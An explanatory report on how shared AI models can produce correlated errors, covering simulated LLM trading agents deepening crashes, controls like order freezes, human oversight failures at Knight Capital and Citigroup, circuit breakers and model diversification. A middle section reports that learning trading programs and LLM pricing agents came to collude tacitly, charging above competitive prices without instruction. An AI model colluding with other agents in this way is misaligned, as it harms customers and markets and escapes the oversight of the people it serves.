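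Making the agents less alike usually raised the number needed for a crash without removing the danger:

| Share of runs that crashed after the false report | 200 agents | 400 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All follow DeepSeek, same decision interval | 92% | 100% |
| Mixture of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor, from day trader to retiree | 4% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
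| Each agent decides at its own interval, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models had no effect here because all three sell on such a report. Varying the agents' timing helped most, though 600 agents with separate intervals still crashed the market in 97% of runs. These results are for a thinly traded share, and the threshold rose roughly in proportion to market depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood reported, but those agents would all have to trade the same share and follow the same model.

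The agents also worsened shocks that involved no false news. A sale that would have lowered the price by 9.2% without them lowered it by 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents were present, and by 35.9% when they decided every minute instead of every four. Faster decisions let the agents sell again before other traders had absorbed the previous sales. Even when bad news was true and the share lost 8% of its value, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value.

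Wang and Saxena tested several controls. One freezes agents' orders for ten minutes after an abnormally sharp one-minute fall, without consulting the LLM. Another stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A third lets agents act on a report only if a second source confirms it. The researchers compared these with the pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies when the price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average.

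| Average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents | False report | Moderate sale | Large sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange's pause never started after the false report, because four minutes of selling lowered the average that sets the band. The loss limit worked only because it made agents stop. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that sold an agent's shares at the same 3% loss, fire sales cut the price by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The order freeze had a drawback too, since it halted 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour in calm conditions.

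Other assumptions favour a quick recovery. The other traders always know that the share is worth $100 and never stop buying, whereas many of the usual buyers left the market during the flash crash of 2010. Freezing the agents might help less if everyone else were also trying to sell.

### Shared opinions or shared rules?

Both of these simulated markets had only one asset, so agents that agreed about it also bought or sold together. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated AI advisers managing portfolios of 20 shares for many clients. In this simulation, the number of AI providers hardly affected how much the advisers sold at the same time.

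Kohli built the simulated market from the daily returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks. The agents' trades then moved prices further, by an amount that rose with the square root of the quantity traded. Every agent combined an opinion about which shares would do well with automatic safety rules. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices became volatile, and 30% of them halved their holdings after a loss of 15%. The agents were formulas, not LLMs, but Kohli used measurements of real LLMs to set how similar their opinions were. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, so two random clients had a 66% chance of using the same provider. Kohli set the correlation between different providers' opinions at 0.48, a figure from the study by Ross and colleagues.

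Kohli also assumed that 40% of the variation in an agent's opinions came from its client's circumstances. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is then:

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

However many clients there are, their agents are equivalent to about 2.0 independent decision-makers (1/0.49). If every client had a different provider, the figure would rise only to 3.5. The assumption about clients affects the figure more. If their circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation, it would be about 6 even with today's concentration of providers.

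Kohli measured extreme selling by the market-wide fall that the agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This fall was 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Provider concentration made no clear difference. When agents held strong opinions, extreme falls were slightly smaller if all of them used a single provider (1.4%) than if their opinions were unrelated (2.1%).

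An agent that prefers one share to another sells the second to buy the first, which barely moves the market as a whole. But the safety rules make agents cut all their holdings together. Given identical opinions, agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling as an older type of automated adviser, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

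Kohli tried several remedies on the same simulated days:

| Change to the agents | Effect on extreme selling |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | none (±5%) |
| Opinions depend more on the client | +6% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap agents' trading once it exceeds 20% of daily volume | −35% |
| Give agents different safety settings | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

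The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and the cap took effect on only 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when Kohli used it alone. The best remedy depended on the rule. Varied settings worked best on rules that react to volatility, because all agents see the same volatility however slowly they trade. Slower trading worked best on rules that react to losses, because it made each cut in holdings less damaging.

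Using more providers did help when a single provider went wrong. A misleading signal that affected only the dominant provider lowered the market by 1.05%, while the same signal at one of ten equal providers lowered it by 0.19%. When every provider received the signal, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how many providers there were. Ross and colleagues argue that using models from more providers will not remove the risk of correlated failure. Kohli's results support this when a signal reaches every provider, but not when the fault is at one provider.

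Part of Kohli's finding follows from the model's design, in which the opinions come from the providers but the safety rules are the same whichever provider a client uses. If an LLM itself decided when to cut a client's holdings, as the DeepSeek agents did in Wang and Saxena's market, clients of the same provider would share a selling rule as well as an opinion. Concentration could then matter for the whole market.

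Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 low slightly higher, because in 2008 they sold early and had begun to buy back before the market bottomed. Such agents are therefore most dangerous in fast falls, when they all cut their holdings within days.

### When agents react to one another

Programs that learn from their own profits can start to coordinate without communicating. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) simulated speculators that know something about an asset's value and learn by trial and error how much to trade. These speculators are reinforcement learning programs, not LLMs, and they repeat whatever has earned them the most.

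Such speculators earn more if they all hold back. Suppose two of them know that an asset priced at £50 is worth £60, every 100 shares they buy raises the price by £1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to £56.67 and each makes about £1,110. If each buys only 250, the price rises only to £55 and each makes £1,250. But either could then make about £1,410 by buying 375 while the other still buys 250, so something has to keep them both from buying more.

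Dou and colleagues found that the programs sustained collusion in two ways. In some markets they learned to punish one another. When the price moved more than expected, they traded aggressively for a while, which wiped out the gain from cheating. This works only when there is so little random trading that cheating shows in the price. In noisier markets, the programs held back because of a shared flaw in how they learned. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck may stop placing large orders permanently, and if all the programs learn in the same way, they all end up avoiding them. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Either can make prices less informative and the market less liquid.

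Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The simulated speculators are limited evidence for this, because such programs usually need a very large number of rounds in an unchanging market to learn. LLMs may need much less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had LLM agents set prices for competing sellers, and the agents soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude.

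Prices and limited capacity can also break up agreement. In the freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, they weakened the LLM agents' initial consensus. As shippers choose the same carrier, it fills up or becomes expensive, so the next shipper has a reason to go elsewhere, even if all the shippers run on the same model.

In a share market, the outcome depends on whether bargain hunters outweigh the agents that sell when prices fall. In Wang and Saxena's market, with 400 DeepSeek agents present, the price fell 8.6% after the large sale when there were twice as many bargain hunters and 31.6% when there were half as many.

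## Can people catch a shared error in time?

The most effective control in Wang and Saxena's simulated market froze the agents' orders without asking anyone. When people have to stop a faulty system themselves, they must notice that something is wrong, find the cause, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Correction time is the total of these steps, and the damage done in the meantime is roughly:

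harm = decisions per minute × share that are wrong × harm per wrong decision × correction time in minutes

Suppose an insurer's AI system pays 600 claims a minute and overpays 2% of them by £500 each, so the insurer loses £6,000 a minute. If staff take 15 minutes to notice, 10 to find the cause, 3 to decide what to do and 2 to switch the system off, the insurer loses £180,000. An instant off switch would save only £12,000, whereas noticing after 5 minutes instead of 15 would save £60,000. If ten such insurers use the same system and all take 30 minutes to stop it, they lose £1.8 million in total.

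The insurer loses less if it can recover the money. In 30 minutes the system makes 360 overpayments. If the insurer spends £20 chasing each one and recovers nine out of ten, it loses 36 × £500 plus 360 × £20, or £25,200. By contrast, a surgeon cannot undo an operation on the wrong patient. The formula also assumes that every error does equal harm, which is often false in a falling market, where each sale can force others to sell.

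### Where the minutes went

Three well-documented failures show how long each step can take, though none was a failure of shared judgement. Knight Capital's and Citigroup's were each the failure of a single firm. CrowdStrike's faulty update hit many organisations at once, but the fault was a software crash.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
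| What went wrong | Old code kept repeating orders | A typing mistake inflated an order | A faulty file crashed computers |
| Time until someone stopped it | 45 minutes | 14 minutes | 78 minutes |
| What took longest | Finding the cause | Noticing | Repairing the crashed machines |
| Damage | Over $460 million lost | $48 million lost | 8.5 million devices affected |

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. In late July 2012 it installed new software for a stock exchange programme due to start on 1 August. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held an old program that split large orders into small ones. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, so the old program now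 kept sending orders without stopping. Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second, and lost about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted.

From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old program, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account that held them also held trades from other sources. The system stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those as well. Staff did not need to understand the fault to disconnect the system, but Knight had no procedure for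 deciding when to do so.

In a 2022 trading error at Citigroup in London, the slow step was noticing the mistake. On 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, creating an order worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that a data feed was down, so the figure the trader used to check the value read minus 58 million, which seemed right.

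A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which no trader could override. The trader dismissed all the others together without scrolling. A second window showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

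Selling began at 8:56:40. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. When European share prices dropped, that desk phoned other traders and read the newswires to find out why, without realising that its own bank was selling. The trader saw a strange position at 9:07, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4%. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team emailed a warning at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the order was cancelled.

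The automatic limits stopped far more of the mistaken order than people did. They blocked $255 billion before trading began and suspended another $163 billion afterwards. The selling program also spread the rest over the whole day, so only about 0.3% of the order went through in 14 minutes. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of an order that would have stopped the whole order.

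CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update fairly quickly, but by then the damage was widespread. The company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A bug in its checking software had let the update through, and the company had trusted the check partly because earlier updates of the same type had worked. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total. Withdrawing the update protected only machines that had not yet received it, and technicians generally had to repair the others by hand.

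CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage files like this one, which were meant to respond quickly to new threats.

### Do people correct wrong advice?

Someone who approves an AI system's decisions one at a time has to spot each error as it comes. Researchers study this by having people answer a question with and without AI advice. The average rate at which people follow the advice is a poor measure of how well they spot errors, because following it is sensible when it is right. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with advice from AI systems, therefore separately measures how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong.

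People can be very bad at catching an AI system's errors, even in their own profession. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

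Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI somewhat. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts judged tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). An expert who first estimated that 40% of the cells were cancerous, and then saw an AI estimate of 60%, would typically answer 49.6% without time pressure and 50.8% with it. The effect was fairly consistent, at about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, but small in practical terms. Experts with more clinical experience relied on the advice less.

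More reliance on AI does not always mean more mistakes. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) reported a similar experiment with the same number of pathology experts, in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first assessment at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not raise this rate, although it seemed to make the resulting errors more serious.

Taking longer doesn't guarantee a better check either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI prediction with people who also saw one of three kinds of explanation. People generally followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones. The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, but much of the increase was on incorrect predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The group that saw the most persuasive explanations took the longest to answer, and may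 have spent the extra time reading arguments for the wrong answer.

AI advice may also hide doubts that would otherwise alert someone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit ignorance once they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong. In an office, "I don't know" often sends a case to a colleague who does. When money was at stake, people said "I don't know" more often, with or without advice, and asked for advice much less. But they could not avoid the advice in the paper's last study, which imitated software that displays AI suggestions unasked.

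These experiments test single decisions and mostly small groups. A reviewer who sees the same fault fifty times in a day may recognise a pattern that nobody could detect in one case, but the experiments do not measure this.

### Is the human check independent?

When many firms share an error, many people have a chance to catch it. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting a fault. If ten firms use the faulty system and their reviewers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 65% (1 − 0.9^10), and that person can warn the others. If all ten ask the same AI assistant whether the decision looks right and accept its answer, the chance drops back towards 10%. Having a second AI system check the decision may not help much either, because AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them.

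In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for signs of such dependence in forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He put 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model, so copying the models would have made it less accurate.

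Spiro tested whether the crowd had copied the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. He compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards what eventually happened, as one would expect when new information arrives. After he allowed for this, a model forecast 50 points above the crowd's was associated with a shift of only about 1 point towards the model. The margin of error ran from about 1 point away from the model to nearly 4 points towards it.

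This is weak evidence that people were still judging independently. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The models also date from well after February 2023, when forecasters could consult only an early ChatGPT that was two months old. And Metaculus attracts skilled forecasters who are scored on their results, so they are unlikely to accept an AI's answer without thinking.

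Spiro's last test found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to establish much, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions, possibly by chance. But if LLMs learned their biases from what people had written, a reviewer can share a model's biases without having used it.

Controlled experiments show more clearly that AI help makes people's work more alike, though they concern writing and not judgement. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from the LLM GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, but those stories also resembled each other more. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write essays alone or with one of two LLMs. Essays by different people became more similar when they used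 a model trained with human feedback, but not when they used one without that training. The similarity came mainly from the model's text, and the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This is some reason to think that reviewers can remain independent if they write down their own assessment before they see the AI's.

### Could a crisis unfold in minutes?

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that with AI, a financial crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. In a crisis, each institution chooses whether to stay or to run, which means selling or withdrawing its money. AI systems can analyse a changing situation and act on it much faster than people can. If they choose to run, prices fall further in less time, and everyone else has less chance to adjust.

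Danielsson and Uthemann add that this can push a market into crisis from a position that used to be safe. Suppose an investor can take £95 out of a fund today, or stay and receive £100 if the other investors stay too, but only £60 if they run first. Staying is the better bet if the chance of a run is below one in eight. An investor who puts the chance at one in five should leave, unless there is time to wait and see. If a run takes a week, the investor can watch for the first large withdrawals and still get out with about £95. If it takes five minutes, waiting is too risky and the investor leaves now. When many investors use the same AI system, they will probably decide to leave at the same time and cause the run they feared.

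The same speed would help if AI traders stayed in the market, because those that recognised a shock as temporary could buy early and end a panic before it spread. Nobody has yet observed whether they would stay or leave in a real crisis, and the simulation results depend on the assumptions used. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, faster decisions made the fall after a large sale deeper. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), list speed under stress separately from the risk that firms using the same models will hold the same positions.

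The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a useful comparison because it was extremely fast without AI agents. On 8 March the California bank announced that it was selling securities and meant to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve. The state regulator closed the bank that day. Lang and Saphir (2023), in *Speed of US bank failures to play starring role*, put the time from working bank to seizure at roughly 36 hours. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) sets it beside other large runs:

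| Bank | Share of deposits withdrawn | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia, 2008 | 4% | 19 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 25%, with 62% more due to leave the next day | 1 day |
| First Republic, 2023 | 57% | 7 to 14 days |

The St. Louis Fed doubts that technology such as smartphones explains most of the difference. Large companies could already move money electronically in 1984, and they made most of the withdrawals in all these runs. Online banking probably saved smaller depositors a few hours, or a day or two at most. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had unusually close connections to one another. Many were technology companies with the same venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to withdraw, and depositors messaged one another during the run. Continental's large depositors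 came from many industries.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure is therefore better evidence that similarity is dangerous than that speed is. It also suggests that AI could contribute to a bank run without moving any money itself, because depositors who have never met could behave like that close-knit group if they all asked the same AI assistant whether their bank was safe.

Before the run began, the authorities had lost most of their time to act. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisors identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued a formal finding only in November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they had finished. The Federal Reserve's review describes the supervisors' approach as "too deliberative". Even a ten-day run would have left little time to fix problems that supervisors had known about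 for more than two years.

### Faster alarms and slower decisions

Automation can also speed up correction. Citigroup's software suspended 242 orders while its staff were searching the news for an explanation, and in 2010 the Chicago exchange's five-second pause began before any person could have reacted. A simple automatic check might have saved Knight Capital too. The SEC faulted the firm for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those entering it. That comparison would have revealed the mismatch almost at once, since 212 orders were coming in and about 1,500 trades a second were going out.

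Breeden doubts that people can approve every action an AI agent takes, and suggests that central banks use AI agents themselves. The agents could combine many kinds of data and simulate how firms might react to one another in a crisis. But an AI monitor may miss the same things as the systems it watches, especially if both rely on the same model. It also has to be selective about its warnings. Citigroup's software produced hundreds of correct warnings, and the people who received them read only a few.

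Many AI decisions are much slower than trading. A recruiter who receives a list of recommended applicants on Monday can still look through the others on Thursday, and can easily change a decision until someone fills the post. A bank can reconsider a refused loan, and a doctor can usually order another test before starting a treatment.

But spare time helps only if somebody uses it to check for errors. The company's own analysis of the pymetrics records missed the racial gaps at particular positions, and independent researchers did not report them until more than three years after the records end. Hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model for some time before outside researchers compared its warnings with patients' outcomes. Errors like these are hard to notice because each one looks like an ordinary decision. A rejected applicant rarely finds out who got the job, and a patient whom the model missed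 may seem to have fallen ill suddenly.

A slow system can do as much damage as a fast one if its errors go unnoticed for long enough. A screening program that makes ten decisions an hour, day and night, makes about 263,000 decisions in three years, which is about the number of trades Knight Capital's servers made in three minutes.

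## What limits the damage, and at what cost?

Remedies for shared errors can allow more time for correction, make systems less alike or reduce the harm from each wrong decision. Stock exchanges have the most experience with the first approach. They can halt trading automatically when prices fall, before anyone has found the cause.

### Halting trading

After the 1987 crash, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt or slow trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. Under the current rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. A halt gives borrowers time to find cash, firms time to check whether their own software is at fault, and buyers time to arrive.

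The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Prices never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, and found little sign of a rush to sell as the index approached the 7% limit. But on three of the four days the halt came within five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush. No one knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. The pandemic was real news, so there was no reason to expect a pause to reverse the fall.

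Trading halts worked much worse in China. Under a rule introduced in January 2016, a fall of 5% in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening, and reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

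The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in. Suppose a fund must raise cash today and the index is down 6%. If the index falls another percentage point, the fund cannot sell until tomorrow, so it sells now and pushes the index closer to the limit. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show with a mathematical model that this rush can make prices more volatile near the limit and a halt more likely. The Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two American ones, so traders who were still in the market after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly.

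The magnet effect probably does not account for the whole fall. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. On 26 January, with the circuit breaker gone, Shanghai's main index still lost 6.4%.

Halts for single shares are more common. For a large US company, exchanges set a band of 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. No trade may take place outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) studied such pauses on Nasdaq and found that they protected investors, broke price trends and helped traders to find a new price, but that afterwards volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

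Trading pauses can themselves disrupt a market when many happen at once. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 securities, many of them funds that hold a basket of shares. Dealers struggle to price a fund when they cannot see the prices of the shares it holds, so a pause in one security made others harder to trade.

None of these rules is designed to detect a false belief. The tariff rumour of April 2025 drove prices up, but the US market-wide halt responds only to falls. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the selling after a false report was too gradual to trigger the single-share pause. Even a five-second pause, like the one in May 2010, can let new orders arrive, but someone still has to find out whether a report is true. If every trader spends a 15-minute halt consulting the same AI model, they may all resume trading with the same mistaken belief.

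### Auctions and small delays

Budish, Cramton and Shim, who analysed the race for speed, proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price.

Suppose a dealer offers a share at £10.00 and news raises its value to £10.05. In a continuous market, the fastest firm buys at £10.00 and makes 5p at the dealer's expense. If the market instead holds an auction every tenth of a second, several firms can bid before the auction closes, and competition pushes the price close to £10.05. The dealer then loses almost nothing, even if its message cancelling the old offer arrives too late. A firm that is five millionths of a second faster than its rivals gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last five millionths of a second before the auction closes, which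 happens one time in 20,000.

Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years before switching to continuous trading in March 2020. The switch came during the pandemic crash, so a simple comparison of trading before and after it is weak evidence about the effects of auctions. Some European exchanges also run short auctions, but alongside much larger continuous markets. The evidence therefore does not show what would happen if a whole modern market moved to auctions.

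More evidence exists on deliberate delays. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives the exchange time to update orders whose prices follow the rest of the market before a faster trader can trade on an outdated price. Edwin Hu (2018), an economist at the SEC, found that overall market quality improved after IEX became a full exchange in 2016.

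In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders that accept a standing offer by one to three thousandths of a second, while dealers could still cancel most offers immediately. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues (2017) found that dealers on Alpha used this time to avoid trades that would lose them money, which left dealers on other exchanges with more of the losses and raised trading costs there. Researchers at the Bank of Canada studied the same change and found no effect on trading costs across the market. A delay that applied equally to everyone would at least not give dealers this advantage.

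Auctions and delays of this length reduce the cost of the race for speed, but they do not give a person time to notice an error, and they would not slow an LLM agent that already takes several seconds to decide. An auction every ten seconds would let a program check a second source without losing its place, but every investor would have to wait. For portfolio decisions, firms could spread their trades over days. In Kohli's simulation, advisers on staggered monthly schedules caused less extreme selling than agents that checked risk daily.

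### Making systems less alike

In Kohli's simulation, using several AI providers helped only when the fault was at one of them. A second system also costs money to test and maintain, and it may be less accurate. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a warning from members, who are experts from finance, technology and universities, that failures can be correlated even where the underlying models differ. Fast, autonomous systems that depend on the same services can fail together for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

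A developer can also try to train models that make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* analyses how far this is possible with a single set of training data. If five banks each need a model to judge borrowers, for example, the developer tries to make every model accurate while keeping the chance low that all five wrongly reject the same person.

Whether training another model would correct a mistake depends on why the first model made it. Training usually involves some chance, such as the random order of the training examples. If a model rejects a good borrower because of that chance, a second model trained on the same data with new random choices may judge them correctly. But if the data include nobody like that borrower, every new model trained on the data will have the same gap.

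For example, if one qualified borrower in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual credit history, and qualified borrowers supply all the records, the chance that a data set contains nobody from the group is:

chance of missing the group = (1 − 1/1,000)^number of records

This is 37% with 1,000 records, 0.7% with 5,000 and about 0.1% with 7,000. *Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. Training five models instead of one does not give such a borrower five real chances.

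If each bank has its own independent data and a 10% chance of misjudging a particular borrower, all five will do so only once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). This requires five times as much data. The alternative is to train all five models on the same data with different random draws. That works if the training method is stable, meaning that with the same random draw it usually gives the borrower the same answer on two different data sets. If q is the chance that one model misjudges the borrower, ρ is the chance that the two answers differ and k is the number of models, the paper proves that:

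chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

This limit holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the data sets the developer might draw. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the chance of a joint mistake is at most 0.24% for at least 90% of possible data sets. For the remaining data sets, all five models may well fail. Stability also requires a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 in this example. The paper therefore recommends separate data unless a developer needs stability for some other reason.

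A developer who cannot get more data can split the existing data between models, but this may make each model less accurate without reducing the errors they share. Suppose two banks can use either copies of one model trained on all the records, which is wrong about 2% of borrowers, or two models trained on half the records each, which are each wrong about 4%. If all borrowers were equally hard to judge, the two separate models would both be wrong about the same person in only 0.16% of cases, compared with 2% for the copies. But the 4% may come entirely from 8% of borrowers whom each model misjudges half the time. Both models are then wrong in 2% of cases (0.08 × 0.5 × 0.5), the same as with the copies, while each bank makes twice as many errors.

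*Monoculture Robust Learning* argues that dividing data may still be worthwhile where joint failure would be catastrophic. But its general guarantee is modest and assumes that some available model would make no mistakes. The results are purely mathematical and cover yes-or-no decisions, so they do not establish how well the method would work for LLMs, whose developers draw on much of the same text and rarely coordinate with rivals to divide it.

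Randomising decisions takes fewer resources because it does not require a new model. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one employer's arbitrary decision is not necessarily morally wrong, but an arbitrary rule is wrong when it shuts the same people out of a large share of opportunities. They suggest adding randomness to prevent this.

Suppose ten employers use the same score and accept everyone above 0.5. A person who scores 0.48 gets ten rejections. If each employer instead runs its own lottery that gives everyone between 0.45 and 0.55 an even chance of acceptance, the chance that all ten reject that person is 1 in 1,024.

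The loss of accuracy is small if the lottery covers only borderline cases. If the score is the true probability that someone will do the job well, and borderline applicants are spread evenly across that group's range, the fixed cutoff yields 52.5 good workers per 100 people accepted from the group, and the lottery yields 50. If the differences between borderline scores are mostly noise, the loss is even smaller.

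Some people would reasonably consider the lottery unfair. An applicant with a score of 0.54 can lose to one with 0.46, and people able to send more applications get more draws. The lottery also doesn't help a good applicant whose score from the shared model is 0.2. Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of jobs applies here too. The case for randomising is therefore strongest where repeated exclusion does lasting harm and the model's scores don't reliably distinguish between borderline applicants.

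### Making each error less costly

Borrowing less reduces the damage from a crowded trade, even if the funds keep the same opinions and trade just as fast. In the earlier example of thirty identical funds, each could hold shares worth five times its capital, and a 2% fall in prices turned into a fall of 14%. With a limit of three times capital, each round of forced sales would be about a third as large as the one before, and the total fall would be about 3%. But the funds would earn less in good years. If shares return 6% and loans cost 4%, a fund at the higher limit earns 14% on its capital, while a fund at the lower limit earns 10%.

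Crowded borrowing is still a problem. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in many countries' government bonds. Information from market participants suggests that these funds cut their positions and so contributed to a recent rise in French bond yields. The effect on other markets was limited.

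Firms can also limit what a system may do without permission. A broker can cap the size of an order, the total a program may trade in an hour or the amount it may lose before it must stop. Since 2010 an SEC rule has required US brokers to have such controls, but Knight Capital's were inadequate when its software failed in 2012. Strict limits block legitimate decisions too. Wang and Saxena's order freeze often stopped agents when nothing was wrong.

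Switching off an AI system can do harm too. Members of the Bank of England's consortium gave the example of a kill switch that stops a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system. A bank therefore needs another way to provide the service. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as in a programme Ukraine launched in 2022. Spare capacity is expensive, and a backup that runs on the same model may repeat the error.

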